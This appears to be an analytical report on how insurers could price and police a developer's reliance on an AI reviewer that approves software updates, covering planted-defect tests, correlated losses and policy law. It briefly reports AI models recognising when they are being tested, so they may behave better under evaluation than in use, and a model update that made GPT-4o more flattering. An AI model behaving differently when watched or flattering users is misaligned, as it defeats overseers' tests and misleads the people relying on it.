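The scan is valuable to the insurer because a flagged company is almost four times as likely to have a claim, and at these prices each group's premiums cover its losses. Yet 70% of the claims come from companies the scan cleared. If a developer's AI reviewer separated safe updates from dangerous ones only this well, and the developer released everything the reviewer cleared, 70% of the dangerous updates would reach customers. A person injured by one of those updates couldn't spread the loss the way the insurer spreads its mistakes over thousands of premiums.

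An underwriter should be careful with evidence that an AI reviewer's scores "predict" failures. The scores might help set the developer's premium but still be a bad reason to dismiss the human panel.

Applicants can also learn what the scanner looks for. A company might fix its public website before it applies and leave worse problems in its internal systems, which the scan can't reach. The insurer would then learn less from a good score than it used to.

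### How similar are these cases to AI safety assessments?

The developer's AI reviewer compares poorly with the other systems in most respects that matter for pricing:

| | Number of judgments | When a mistake comes to light | Can one fault cause many losses? | Worst loss from one mistake | How often the system changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving | Continuous, over millions of miles a month | Usually at once | Yes, if every car has the same flaw | A serious crash | With each software release |
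| Eye screening | One for each patient | Perhaps months or years later | Yes, though each patient's illness is separate | One patient's sight | Probably seldom, since the FDA clears a particular system |
| Cyber scans | At least one for each applicant | When someone attacks the company | Yes, if the scan overlooks a common weakness | One policy's limit | Whenever its seller updates it |
| The hypothetical developer's AI reviewer | 40 a year | When a released defect causes harm | Yes, if other developers use the same model | $25 million in the example, possibly far more | With each new model |

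Automated driving has the best data largely because crashes are frequent, hard to miss and limited in size. A car insurer can pay for hundreds of ordinary crashes while it learns what to charge, whereas an insurer with one $25 million policy might have to pay the whole limit before learning anything about how to price the risk.

A large number of judgments can be falsely reassuring when one system makes them all. Every Waymo car with the same software may mishandle the same unusual junction, so the company's 116 million miles aren't 116 million separate tests. Still, any resulting crashes would happen one at a time, and Waymo could stop its fleet after the first few. But a widely used AI reviewer with a flaw could approve dangerous updates at several companies before any of the updates caused visible harm.

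Insurers often start a new line of business with low limits and expand it as claims data accumulate. Trout and colleagues argue that this won't work for AI agents, because the technology changes faster than the data arrive. They suggest that insurers use performance test results in place of some of the missing claims data, and work with the companies that supply AI models to track how policyholders use them.

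Lemonade already works with Tesla, which gives it data that other insurers didn't have. But Tesla also makes the software, publishes the crash figures that Lemonade cites, and sells more cars if they are cheap to insure. An AI company that supplied both the reviewer and the evidence of its accuracy would have a similar conflict of interest, so an insurer would want some test results that the company had not produced.

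## How could an underwriter price reliance on an AI safety assessment?

To set a premium, an underwriter first estimates how often something will go wrong and what it will cost. For the hypothetical developer, the uncertain part is the share of defective updates that the AI reviewer would approve. The underwriter can measure that share fairly well for common defects by giving the reviewer updates with known faults. Rare disasters are much harder to price, and so are mistakes that many customers' reviewers make at once.

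### A formula for the premium

Trout and colleagues suggest a schematic formula for insuring AI agents, which also works for an AI reviewer:

$$\text{premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{system} \times \text{sector} \times \text{accumulation}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

The table defines each term and gives a value for the hypothetical developer, assuming that its reviewer misses 5% of defects. The values for the last four terms are invented.

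| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average cost of one failure | $25 million |
| Probability | Chance of a failure each time the customer uses the system | 2% × 5% = 0.1% per update |
| Exposure | How much the customer uses the system | 40 updates a year |
| System | Adjustment for the system's design and safeguards | 0.9, a 10% discount |
| Sector | Adjustment for the customer's industry | 1, no change |
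| Accumulation | Extra charge because one cause could produce many claims | 1.3 |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium that the insurer keeps as profit | 10% |

Multiplying the first three terms gives an expected loss of $1 million a year. The adjustments raise this to $1.17 million, and dividing by 0.9 gives a premium of $1.3 million. The formula leaves out the insurer's running costs, so the underwriter would have to add commissions and engineers' wages.

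The miss rate matters much more than the adjustments. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% on the strength of engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. A bad AI reviewer would cost six times as much to insure as a good one:

| Reviewer | Defects missed | Average time between defective releases | Expected loss per year |
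|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI reviewer | 5% | 25 years | $1 million |
| Human panel | 10% | 12.5 years | $2 million |
| Bad AI reviewer | 30% | About 4 years | $6 million |

Each extra percentage point in the miss rate adds $200,000 a year. An underwriter who gets that rate badly wrong can't correct the price with a discount for good record-keeping.

An underwriter can also count the same safeguard twice when setting the discount. Suppose a second program catches some of the reviewer's mistakes. If that program was running during the test, the measured miss rate already reflects it, and the developer shouldn't get a further discount for having it.

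Trout and colleagues want insurers to measure exposure by how much a customer uses AI, because revenue and staff numbers are crude substitutes. The natural unit for the developer is the update, and a faster reviewer may lead it to release more of them. If it ships 120 updates a year instead of 40, the expected loss with the good AI reviewer rises to $3 million, compared with $2 million for the human panel, so the public would face more danger despite the better reviewer.

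### Testing instead of waiting for claims

Insurers usually estimate the probability of a loss from past claims. An executive at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re asked on a conference panel whether insurers should do the same for AI or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them", The Royal Gazette reported.

Trout and colleagues favor stress tests until claims data improve, and call the test scores "quasi-actuarial data". They propose two kinds. Performance evaluations run the system under the conditions it will meet in use and count its failures, which gives the probability of failure. In red teaming, people try to make the system fail, which helps show how severe a failure could be. Trout's employer runs tests like these, so it would benefit if insurers adopted the proposal.

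There is still a good argument for it, because old claims can mislead. AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, according to a rough index that Trout's employer compiled. An insurer still using the 2023 rate in 2025 would have expected about five times as many incidents as occurred. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and they think the worst incidents became more expensive over the same years.

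Industry averages also hide differences between customers. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several comparable models, they got far more from some than from others, apparently because the developers had installed different safeguards. Testing a customer's own system can reveal such a difference before anyone makes a claim.

To test the developer's reviewer, the underwriter could plant defects in 60 updates and count how many the reviewer approves. Suppose it catches all 60. A reviewer that really missed 5% of defects would do this with probability

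$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046.$$

A reviewer that missed 5% of cases would get a perfect score less than once in 20 attempts, so a perfect score gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of test cases gives a good approximation of this bound. A reviewer that missed 10%, like the human panel, would get a perfect score about once in 560 attempts.

The underwriter could then price the policy as if the miss rate were 5%, for an expected loss of $1 million, though the true rate might be much lower. If the reviewer had missed three of the 60 defects, the best estimate would be 5%, but the 95% upper bound would be about 12%. Pricing at that bound would give an expected loss of about $2.5 million, more than with the human panel.

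All this holds only if the planted defects resemble real ones. Engineers plant the kinds of defects they can think of. Suppose those kinds make up half of the real defects, and the reviewer catches all of those but misses 60% of the rest. The reviewer would get a perfect score no matter how many defects the engineers planted, but would still miss 30% of real defects. The insurer would expect to lose $1 million a year but would actually lose $6 million.

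Real past defects would make a better test, but the developer produces only 0.8 a year and would need 75 years to collect 60. An insurer with 100 similar customers could collect them in nine months. That collection would still omit defects that nobody ever found.

The underwriter should also include some safe updates, since a reviewer could otherwise catch every defect and get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Users would soon replace such a reviewer, and the insurer couldn't use its score to judge the replacement.

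Repeated attempts can also make a perfect score misleading. If a developer tried 20 different reviewers, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and tested each on 60 new defects, there would be a 61% chance that at least one got a perfect score. The underwriter therefore needs to see the results for the other 19 as well. Anthropic found that AI models can often tell when they are being tested, so a perfect score may also partly reflect good behavior that won't continue in ordinary use.

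### When people and the AI miss the same defects

The developer might keep its panel and add the AI, so that a defect escapes only if both miss it. The chance of that is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{panel misses}) \times P(\text{AI misses, given that the panel missed}).$$

If the panel and the AI make mistakes independently, the AI misses 5% of the defects the panel missed, the same rate as for defects in general. Then 10% × 5% = 0.5% of defects escape both, and the expected loss is only $100,000 a year.

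But some defects are hard for any reviewer to catch. If the AI misses half of what the panel misses, 10% × 50% = 5% of defects escape both, and the expected loss is $1 million. An underwriter who assumed independence would have charged a tenth of the right price. A 5% escape rate is the worst case for an AI that misses 5% of defects overall, because it means the panel catches none of the defects the AI misses.

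People and AI may miss the same defects because both rely on the same incomplete test results, or because the people read the AI's verdict before forming their own. AI reviewers can influence one another too. Trout and colleagues describe a study in which two AI agents received the same scam message and each correctly judged it fake. They then treated each other's agreement as confirmation instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the security of the system they were overseeing.

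The underwriter could measure the overlap by giving both reviewers the same planted defects. The test would have to be large, because only the defects that the panel misses are informative. The underwriter would have to plant about 600 defects to find 60 that the panel misses.

The overlap also affects whether the panel is worth its cost. An earlier example assumed that the panel costs $1.5 million a year more than the AI. If the AI misses 5%, adding an independent panel prevents $900,000 of expected harm a year, which is less than the panel costs. If the AI misses 30%, the panel prevents $5.4 million. A developer that doesn't know its AI's miss rate therefore has good reason to keep the panel until it knows the rate.

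### Disasters too rare to test for

Suppose one update in 10,000 could cause a disaster that costs $10 billion, perhaps by letting the agent attack other companies' networks. At 40 updates a year, the expected loss is

$$40 \times 0.0001 \times \$10\text{ billion} = \$40\text{ million}.$$

That is 40 times the expected loss from ordinary defects with the good AI reviewer, even though the disaster would happen only about once in 250 years.

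To show with 95% confidence that the disaster rate is below one in 10,000, the underwriter would need about 30,000 independent trials without a disaster. At 40 updates a year, ordinary use would take 750 years to produce that many trials, and the developer will have replaced its models many times before then.

Simulated trials are much faster, so a computer can run 30,000 of them, but they may not be independent. If engineers write 100 scenarios and run slight variations of each 300 times, nearly all the variations of a scenario may turn out the same way. In the worst case, the test provides only as much evidence as 100 independent trials, which shows that the rate is below about 3%. The upper bound on the expected loss would then be about $12 billion a year, which is useless for setting a price.

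Engineers sometimes get around this problem by testing safeguards one at a time. Suppose a disaster happens only if four safeguards fail together, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 times, and about 30 trials of each safeguard without a failure would bound its failure rate at 10%. But if all four use the same AI model, one blind spot could defeat them all, and the true risk could be up to 1,000 times higher than calculated.

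A policy limit protects the insurer from most of this uncertainty. With a limit of $25 million, the disaster adds only 40 × 0.0001 × $25 million = $100,000 to the insurer's expected loss. The insurer can sell such a policy without knowing whether the disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. But preventing the disaster would save the insurer only $100,000 a year, compared with the $40 million it would be worth to everyone. The premium would therefore give the developer very little reason to guard against the disaster.

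### One cause and a hundred claims

An insurer usually makes its losses predictable by covering many customers who are unlikely to have accidents at the same time. An insurer with 100 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, there will usually be only a few in a year, or none. But if the only cause of loss is a flaw in a model that all 100 customers use, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of 100.

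| | Independent losses | Simultaneous losses |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | About $10 million | About $100 million |
| Chance of a year without claims | 37% | 99% |
| Money needed to pay every claim in at least 99.5% of years | $40 million | $1 billion |

The standard deviation measures how far yearly losses typically fall from the average. Most real cases lie between the two columns. If $L$ is the size of each loss, $n$ the number of policies, $p$ the chance of a loss on each, and $\rho$ the correlation between any two policies, then the standard deviation is

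$$L\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}.$$

A correlation of only 0.1 between policies raises the standard deviation of the total loss from about $10 million to about $33 million. Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. With 10,000 independent policies, the standard deviation would be about a tenth of the average total loss, but with a correlation of 0.1 it would still be more than three times the average.

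The insurer has to hold capital against bad years, and its investors expect a return on it. Suppose they want 10% a year on whatever the insurer holds beyond its average loss. Each premium must then cover the customer's expected loss of $100,000 plus a share of that return. With independent losses, the extra capital is $30 million, the return is $3 million, and the premium is $130,000. With simultaneous losses, the extra capital is $990 million, the return is $99 million, and the premium is about $1.1 million. Few customers would pay 11 times their expected loss.

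The accumulation term in the premium formula is meant to reflect this cost, and Trout and colleagues say it is the most uncertain part. They think the risk is low or manageable for now but will grow quickly. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

The clearest common cause is a change to a popular model. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more flattering, and the company withdrew the update a week later. If a model suddenly became more agreeable, a reviewer built on it might become more lenient at every company that used it. Retiring a model could be a problem too, because all its customers would have to switch to reviewers their insurers hadn't tested.

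Trout and colleagues point out that most companies that build on these models keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps when a model stops working, but not with false clearances, because a reviewer that wrongly approves an update appears to be working normally, so nobody switches.

Customers that use different models can still suffer losses at the same time. For example, if an appeals court ruled that releasing a product on an AI's approval alone was negligent, every developer that had done so would become more expensive to insure on the same day.

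A flawed reviewer would probably do less damage than the example of simultaneous losses suggests, because it causes harm only when an update is defective. If 100 developers like the hypothetical one used the same reviewer, they would produce about 20 defective updates in three months. If a flaw raised the reviewer's miss rate from 5% to 50% during that time, about ten defective updates would reach customers instead of one. Insured losses would be about $250 million instead of $25 million, which is serious but less than if all 100 developers made claims at once.

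The danger is greater if the products and the reviewer use the same model. A flaw in that model could create the same defect in every product and prevent the reviewer from detecting it.

### Excluding failures of the underlying model

Trout and colleagues recommend an exclusion for hallucinations, outages and systemic defects in an upstream foundation model. They compare this to a common limit on business interruption cover, where an insurer declines to pay for some failures at other companies. The exclusion leaves the insurer with risks that vary from one customer to the next, such as badly written instructions or a missing safeguard.

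To apply it, a claims adjuster would need to find out why the AI reviewer approved the defective update. Trout and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The adjuster could give the same input to the foundation model without the developer's added software, check any data the developer used for further training, look up which documents the reviewer retrieved, and see whether the developer's instructions put undue pressure on it. If the foundation model also approves the update on its own, the fault probably lies in that model. Trout and colleagues expect that few claims will be large enough to justify this work.

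Under the exclusion, the developer would be paid if its own instructions caused the mistake but not if the model did. After an accident, the developer would therefore want to show that its own engineers were at fault, and the insurer would have to argue that the engineers had done their job properly.

This exclusion could also remove most of the cover the developer needs. If 70% of false clearances came from the model's limitations, a policy with this exclusion would cover only $300,000 of the $1 million expected loss from a good AI reviewer. The insurer would also have less reason to test the model, since it wouldn't pay for the model's mistakes.

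Trout and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that no single customer can control an upstream failure. That is true of an outage, but a developer chooses which model reviews its updates, whether to add a second model from another company, and whether people check the results. An insurer that covered at least some upstream failures could reward good choices.

It could do this by capping such losses instead of excluding them. With a limit of $1 million per policy for any failure of a shared model, the 100 policies in the earlier example could cost the insurer at most $100 million in a bad year instead of $1 billion. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to adopt explicit limits like this, or exclusions for events at a model provider, before governments or investors agree to share the risk.

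### Does the risk meet the usual conditions for insurance?

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five concern the losses: whether they occur at random, how large the worst could be, their average size, how often they happen, and whether the customer knows much more than the insurer. The two market criteria are whether premiums are adequate and whether the limits on cover are acceptable. The last two are whether the insurance is consistent with public policy and whether the law permits it.

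The Geneva Association (2025) applied these criteria to generative AI and found the worst problems with three of them: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the gap between what customers and insurers know. According to CSIS, the association found lesser problems with five others and none with the ninth.

An underwriter who knows that a product controls furnaces can estimate severity from the cost of past furnace fires, whether or not an AI approved the software. CSIS concludes that without a stable average loss, "the premium is a guess", and lists cases that range from 812 Canadian dollars, over a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The list also includes a $25 million theft in which criminals used a fake video of a company's executives, and a $110 million defamation claim against Google, which no one has paid. These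 cases have little in common, and an insurer wouldn't calculate one average for copyright disputes, fraud and refunds.

The gap in knowledge is harder to dismiss. The Geneva Association found that companies tend to be more interested in insurance if they use generative AI heavily or have already had a serious incident with it. That could be a sign of adverse selection, although heavy users would want more cover even if they were careful.

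Leung and colleagues condense Berliner's list to six criteria and judge some AI risks more favorably. The first two results columns below are theirs, and the last applies the same criteria to the hypothetical developer.

| Criterion | A model's hallucinations | Failure of a foundation model that many customers share | The developer's reliance on its AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses occur by chance | Met | Met | Met, if the developer doesn't know of the defect |
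| The insurer can estimate frequency and cost | Met | Partly met | Partly met, through tests for common defects |
| Customers' losses are independent | Met | Not met | Partly met, since other developers may use the same model |
| The largest loss is limited | Met | Not met | Met for the insurer, through the policy limit |
| Both sides can accept the price | Met | Not met | Probably met, if the reviewer tests well |
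| No deliberate harm or moral hazard | Met | Met | Partly met, since cover makes it cheaper to dismiss the panel |

The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they cover different things. The Geneva Association considered generative AI as a whole, including its worst possible losses. Leung and colleagues considered one kind of failure at a time and treated the largest loss as limited if a policy caps it. A policy limit makes a risk easier to insure, but someone still bears the harm beyond that limit.

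Leung and colleagues also argue that insurers can price hallucinations because several already offer cover for them. The existing cover shows that insurers are willing to name a price, but they might do that even if they were guessing.

### Are insurers pricing the risk or guessing?

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have handled "known unknowns" well before. Their main example is nuclear insurers' estimate of the accident rate, which they credit largely to the insurers' own engineers and inspections. The example is encouraging, but it involves a single technology that changed slowly, and the insurers may have been partly lucky.

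They also cite cyber insurance. Among the 20 largest US groups that sell it, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios paid out 29% less of their premiums than the market average, which Trout and colleagues attribute partly to better selection and advice. But sorting insurers by their results will always produce some gap. If the sorting was redone each year, a different group of lucky insurers could come out ahead every time. The evidence would be stronger if the same insurers kept having low loss ratios, and Trout and colleagues mention two specialists with good reported results.

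Skeptics say that AI insurers lack a proven link between test results and insurance claims. Joerg Proeve, in Insurance Thought Leadership, writes that underwriters also need a way to add up the risk across many customers, and that a model's hallucination rate changes with the test questions, the evaluator, the model version and how a business uses the model.

According to Global Reinsurance, Gallagher Re thinks benchmarks, which score a model on fixed tasks, don't fully capture how it behaves outside controlled conditions. Some models are also unavailable for outside testing, and Ed Pocock, who wrote the broker's report, uses Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview as his example. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, he thinks insurers without independent access may charge for their own uncertainty instead of the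 actual risk. A developer might well use an AI reviewer built on a model that its insurer can't examine.

What insurers cover so far doesn't closely match the record of AI failures. Leung and colleagues compared their map of the market with 3,054 publicly reported incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven insurance products expressly covered a model's gradual loss of accuracy, which appeared in none of the incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem. The mismatch is some evidence that insurers are guessing, but a gradual loss of accuracy rarely makes the news and may still cost companies money.

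Charging for uncertainty can be useful if the customer can reduce it. After 60 planted defects and no misses, the insurer might charge the developer for a 5% miss rate even if the true rate is below 1%. With 300 planted defects and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate falls to 1%, and the pure premium falls from $1 million to $200,000 a year. If each planted defect costs $1,000 to make, the extra 240 cost $240,000 and save the developer $800,000 in the first year. The underwriter could also learn something from the developer's choice alone, since a careful developer would pay for the larger test and one that suspected its reviewer was bad would not.

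An underwriter with only one customer might not find out for years that it misjudged the miss rate. Suppose the insurer charges for a 5% miss rate when the true rate is 30%. The developer still has a 30% chance of going five years without a defective release. With 100 such customers, the insurer would expect four claims in the first year and get about 24, so it would discover the mistake quickly. But at $25 million a claim, it would pay about $500 million more than expected.

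With limits of $5 million per policy, the same mistake would cost about $100 million. Low limits are therefore a sensible way for insurers to learn from claims, provided that the reviewers stay the same long enough for the claims to be informative. If customers switch to a new model after six months, the insurer has to start again with a test.

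## How could an insurer police that reliance?

An underwriter can learn little from a good test result in January about what the developer will do in June. By then the developer may have moved its AI reviewer to a new model, or its engineers may have stopped checking the reviewer's verdicts. To keep the risk close to the one it priced, an insurer has to ask questions before selling the policy, write the developer's promises into the contract, and later find out whether the developer kept them.

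Suppose the hypothetical developer has replaced its panel with an AI reviewer but still has two engineers re-examine 10 of its 40 updates a year. In January it applies for a one-year policy with a $25 million limit.

### Questions on the application

Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether an AI system recommends actions or carries them out, and whether it works alone or with other agents. They also suggest asking what authority the company's AI risk manager has, and whether that person can explain the main safeguards.

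An underwriter assessing an AI reviewer should first ask exactly which decisions the AI makes. A company that says "AI reviews our updates" could mean that a program lists possible problems for an engineer, or that the program's approval sends an update straight to customers. The company's answer should also cover exceptions, such as urgent fixes that skip the usual process.

The underwriter should then ask how often people overrule the AI reviewer, and in which direction. An engineer who blocks an update that the AI cleared has probably found a false clearance. If managers often release updates that the AI blocked, those blocks aren't protecting anyone.

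Serious false clearances are too rare to show up in these figures, however. The engineers see a quarter of the updates, so if the reviewer misses 5% of defects, the number of false clearances they come across each year is

$$40 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 \times 0.25 = 0.01,$$

or one a century. Even if the reviewer misses 30%, they would come across one only about every 17 years. Disagreements over minor faults are more common, so the underwriter could learn more from those.

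The insurer should also ask on the application whether the AI reviewer shares a base model with the product it reviews, since a flaw in that model could both cause a defect and make the reviewer miss it. A developer that bought its reviewer from another company may not know, in which case the underwriter should ask the supplier.

The exact wording of these questions matters. In 2022 the insurer Travelers tried to rescind a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, by the law firm Taft, explains that ICS had answered "yes" when asked if it required multi-factor authentication "for administrative or privileged access". Travelers took this to mean that ICS protected its servers that way, and found that it didn't. Taft thought Travelers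 might have trouble proving its case. Insurance Journal reported that no court had to decide, because the two companies agreed that the policy was void from the start and covered no claims, past or future.

An insurer would do better to ask how many updates a person examined last year before seeing the AI's verdict. Asking whether a person checks the AI's verdicts would invite the same kind of dispute.

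### Promises in the contract

The insurer could make cover depend on terms like those in the left column below. These are all hypothetical. Some private contracts may already contain similar terms, but sellers of AI insurance publish little of their policy wording.

| Hypothetical term | Closest public equivalent |
|---|---|
| The insurer tests the reviewer with 15 planted defects every quarter, and again whenever the reviewer changes | The AIUC-1 standard requires quarterly tests, but of the AI agent and not of whatever reviews it |
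| Engineers re-examine 10 updates a year, which the insurer picks at random, before they see the AI's verdict | None that sellers advertise |
| The developer keeps each verdict, the evidence behind it and the reviewer's version number for three years | AIUC-1 requires a record of each approval and its evidence |
| The developer gives 14 days' notice before changing the reviewer's model or instructions | None that sellers advertise, though AIUC-1 requires tests of important changes |
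| If the reviewer misses three or more defects in a test, people review every update until it passes | Munich Re sets a similar threshold for a model's errors, but crossing it triggers a payment |

The planted defects work only if the staff who run the reviewer do not know which updates contain them, and someone must make sure that those updates never reach customers. The random sample of ten updates a year will seldom include a serious defect, but reviewing it keeps the engineers in practice and shows whether anyone still checks the updates.

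Choosing how many misses should send the developer back to human review involves a trade-off. The table compares two possible triggers for a 15-defect test.

| Trigger | Chance that one test catches a reviewer that misses 30% | Chance that a reviewer that misses 5% fails at least one of four tests in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more misses | 96% | 53% |
| Three or more misses | 87% | 14% |

With the stricter trigger, a developer with a good reviewer would have to return to human review in about half of all years. Three months of the panel would cost about $375,000, based on the earlier figure of $1.5 million a year. The developer would also need enough people, and two engineers who normally check 10 updates a year may not manage 40. The contract should therefore require trained reviewers on call, or the developer may keep using the AI and hope that nothing goes wrong.

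### After a loss

In May the developer moves its reviewer to a new base model without notifying the insurer or arranging the extra test. In June the new reviewer clears a defective update. The developer arranges the test in July, and the reviewer passes. In September the June update causes $25 million of harm.

A claims adjuster would compare what the developer did with what it had promised. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers require the necessary records in advance, because otherwise the adjuster has little more than the policyholder's account. They also want investigators to examine management decisions, for example by checking whether anyone ignored warnings from earlier tests or let over-reliance on the technology become routine.

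In this case, the version numbers in the logs would show the change in May. Whether the insurer could then refuse to pay depends on the law that governs the policy and on the kind of term the developer broke.

### False statements

A representation is a statement of fact that an applicant makes to get a policy. American states have different rules on false representations. New York's statute, *Representations by the insured* (New York State Senate, 2014), lets an insurer escape a policy only if it would have refused "to make such contract" had it known the truth. The insurer's past treatment of similar applicants counts as evidence of what it would have done. An insurer that would only have charged more might still argue that a policy at a higher price is a different contract.

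Barclay Damon's *Policy Void for Innocent Material Misrepresentation in Application* (2008) explains that in New York even an innocent misstatement voids the policy from the start if it is material. A company could lose its entire cover because a manager told the insurer that engineers were still checking updates, believing it was true, when they had stopped months before.

Britain's *Insurance Act 2015* is more lenient towards businesses that make honest mistakes. An applicant must give the insurer a "fair presentation of the risk", which includes disclosing every material circumstance that its senior managers know about or that a reasonable search would have revealed. Such a search would probably include the AI reviewer's logs, so the managers couldn't use not having read them as an excuse.

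If the applicant breaks this duty deliberately or recklessly, the *Insurance Act 2015* lets the insurer avoid the contract (treat it as if it had never existed), refuse all claims and keep the premium. The remedy for other breaches depends on what the insurer would have done with the right information. If it would have charged more, it can reduce the payout proportionately. For example, if it charged the developer $1.3 million but would have charged $2.6 million had it known that the engineers had stopped checking, it would owe half of the $25 million.

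### Broken promises

The developer's answers in January were true, so the insurer has to rely on the promises in the contract. In insurance, a warranty is a promise that some fact is true or will stay true while the policy lasts. English lawyers also distinguish a condition precedent, whose breach lets the insurer decline the claim, from a mere condition, whose breach only entitles the insurer to damages. Pinsent Masons' *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent* notes that damages are of little use, because the insurer rarely loses much from the breach. The insurer can't solve this by calling every term a condition precedent, since a court may disagree with the label. A vague duty to "maintain appropriate human oversight" might therefore give the insurer very little protection.

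The British Act also stops an insurer from using a general clause in the policy to turn a business's application answers into warranties, so the insurer needs a separate promise about future conduct. In 2025 the Court of Appeal considered a policy that covered a warehouse keeper on condition that it "continuously trades under the conditions declared and approved by underwriters in writing". Deneys' *Representations warranties and the UK Insurance Act 2015* reports that the court held that this condition was a warranty about the future. Keoghs' *Lonham Group Ltd v Scotbeef Limited* reports that the warehouse keeper had broken its promises, so the insurer owed nothing and the claim by a company called Scotbeef failed. A promise to retest every new reviewer would probably count as a warranty too.

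Breaking a warranty no longer ends a British policy for good. The insurer is not liable for losses that occur between the breach and its remedy, or for later losses that result from something that happened in that period. The developer remedied the breach in July, so the policy would cover losses from an update that the reviewer cleared in August. The harm in September came from an update released in June, before the test, so the insurer could refuse to pay for it.

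The developer still has one defense under section 11 of the Act. It can recover if it shows that skipping the test could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred, in the circumstances in which it occurred. The developer would point out that the reviewer passed in July, so an earlier test would probably not have stopped the June update.

That may not be enough. The official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* let the insurer rely on a breach that could have had "some bearing on the risk", and Stewarts' *Breach of warranty by policyholder would preclude cover* quotes another passage that requires no direct causal link between the breach and the loss. According to Stewarts, the judge in *Mok Petro v Argo*, a 2024 case about petrochemical cargoes, took the view that a breach of warranty could defeat cover even if that breach could not have caused the loss. The judge's remarks weren't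 necessary to the decision, so other courts don't have to follow them, though HSF Kramer's *First case on section 11 Insurance Act 2015* describes the judgment as the first to consider the section.

New York applies a broader test based on risk. Under the New York State Senate's *Warranty defined; effect of breach* (2014), a breach defeats a claim only if it "materially increases the risk of loss" within the policy's coverage. The Commercial Division Blog describes a bar that had promised to keep its fire and burglar alarms working throughout the policy. It had not set the alarm, and an appeals court upheld the insurer's refusal to pay. Using an untested reviewer looks similar to leaving the alarm off, but the insurer would have a much weaker case if the engineers had re-examined nine updates instead of ten.

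Oddly, the developer might have less protection if it lost some harmless logs, because logs help explain an accident but do little to prevent one. Section 11 applies only to terms that tend to reduce the risk of some kind of loss. New York's rule defines a warranty in a similar way, and it does not affect any duty to provide proof after a loss. If a policy made payment depend on complete logs, the developer might lose its cover over missing records that had nothing to do with the accident. An insurer that wants customers to trust it should write that term narrowly.

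### Annual policies and monthly changes

The developer may change its reviewer's model every month during a year-long policy, so insurers can test after each change instead of on a fixed schedule. But at $1,000 for each planted defect, a full 60-defect test every month would cost $720,000 a year, about 55% of a $1.3 million premium. Boiler insurers spent a similar share on inspection, but here that spending would leave only $580,000 for claims that average $1 million. A 15-defect test each month would cost $180,000 a year, and the insurer could run the full test only when the base model changes.

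The insurer also needs to know when something has changed. Trout and colleagues propose that model providers and cloud companies send insurers telemetry, which is automatically collected data about how a customer uses a system. It could include the model version, whether the provider's filters are on, and whether the steps that call for human approval occur as designed. This data could reveal an unannounced change within days, but it wouldn't show whether the person who clicked "approve" had read what they were approving.

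A developer may also have reason to keep quiet about a change. In New York, an insurer can cancel some business policies midyear if a change substantially increases the risk, according to a summary of the law by Big I New York, an insurance agents' association. A developer that reported such a change could lose its cover. The insurer could remove this fear by promising in the contract to continue cover while it tests the new reviewer, as long as people check the reviewer's verdicts in the meantime.

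### Limited access

Joerg Proeve writes in Insurance Thought Leadership that customers resist opening their internal data to insurers because they worry that the insurer will use it against them in a claim dispute. The *Scotbeef* and Travelers cases show that this worry is reasonable. Insurers also have a reason not to look, which Proeve learned at a cyber insurance firm. If an insurer finds a weakness in a customer's network and does nothing about it, the insurer may face a claim itself.

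An insurer also cannot scan an AI reviewer from outside, as it can a company's network. Proeve points out that a public chatbot reveals nothing about an agent's authority or the thresholds at which it needs approval.

A test with planted defects avoids much of this. The insurer submits updates and counts the verdicts, so it doesn't need to see the model's internals or the developer's old records. Trout and colleagues would reward applicants who share summary scores and charge less to those who give evaluators deeper access. An outside custodian could hold the detailed logs and release them to the insurer only after a claim.

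Trout and colleagues doubt that investigators will soon be able to examine a model's internal processing after an accident, partly because the methods are immature and partly because model companies guard their trade secrets. The insurer may then never learn why the reviewer approved the June update, but it doesn't need that explanation to establish that the developer skipped a test.

### Ticked boxes and withheld findings

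Proeve recalls that applicants for cyber insurance ticked "yes" for multi-factor authentication but half the time hadn't deployed it properly. Insurers began to verify the answers only after ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021. He sees AI underwriters making the same mistake by relying on descriptions of approval processes and human oversight.

Accurate answers to the usual cyber questions wouldn't help much either. Hinton reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to underwriters, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that standard cyber controls would have made no difference in 329 of them. A password check, for example, can confirm who approved an update but not whether they were right to approve it.

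An applicant can also stay silent about a bad result. Suppose the developer privately tests its reviewer, finds that it misses 10 of 60 defects, and doesn't tell the insurer. In Britain this would probably breach the duty of fair presentation, which also covers problems that a manager suspected but deliberately avoided confirming. New York's statute concerns false statements, so an underwriter there should ask for every test the developer has run, including those it abandoned.

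An insurer can best police reliance by asking for records instead of yes-or-no answers, and by checking some of those records without warning. A developer that lies then risks losing its cover. This threat is crude, because it takes effect after people have been hurt. If the developer has only $5 million, the injured people lose the most when the insurer successfully refuses to pay.
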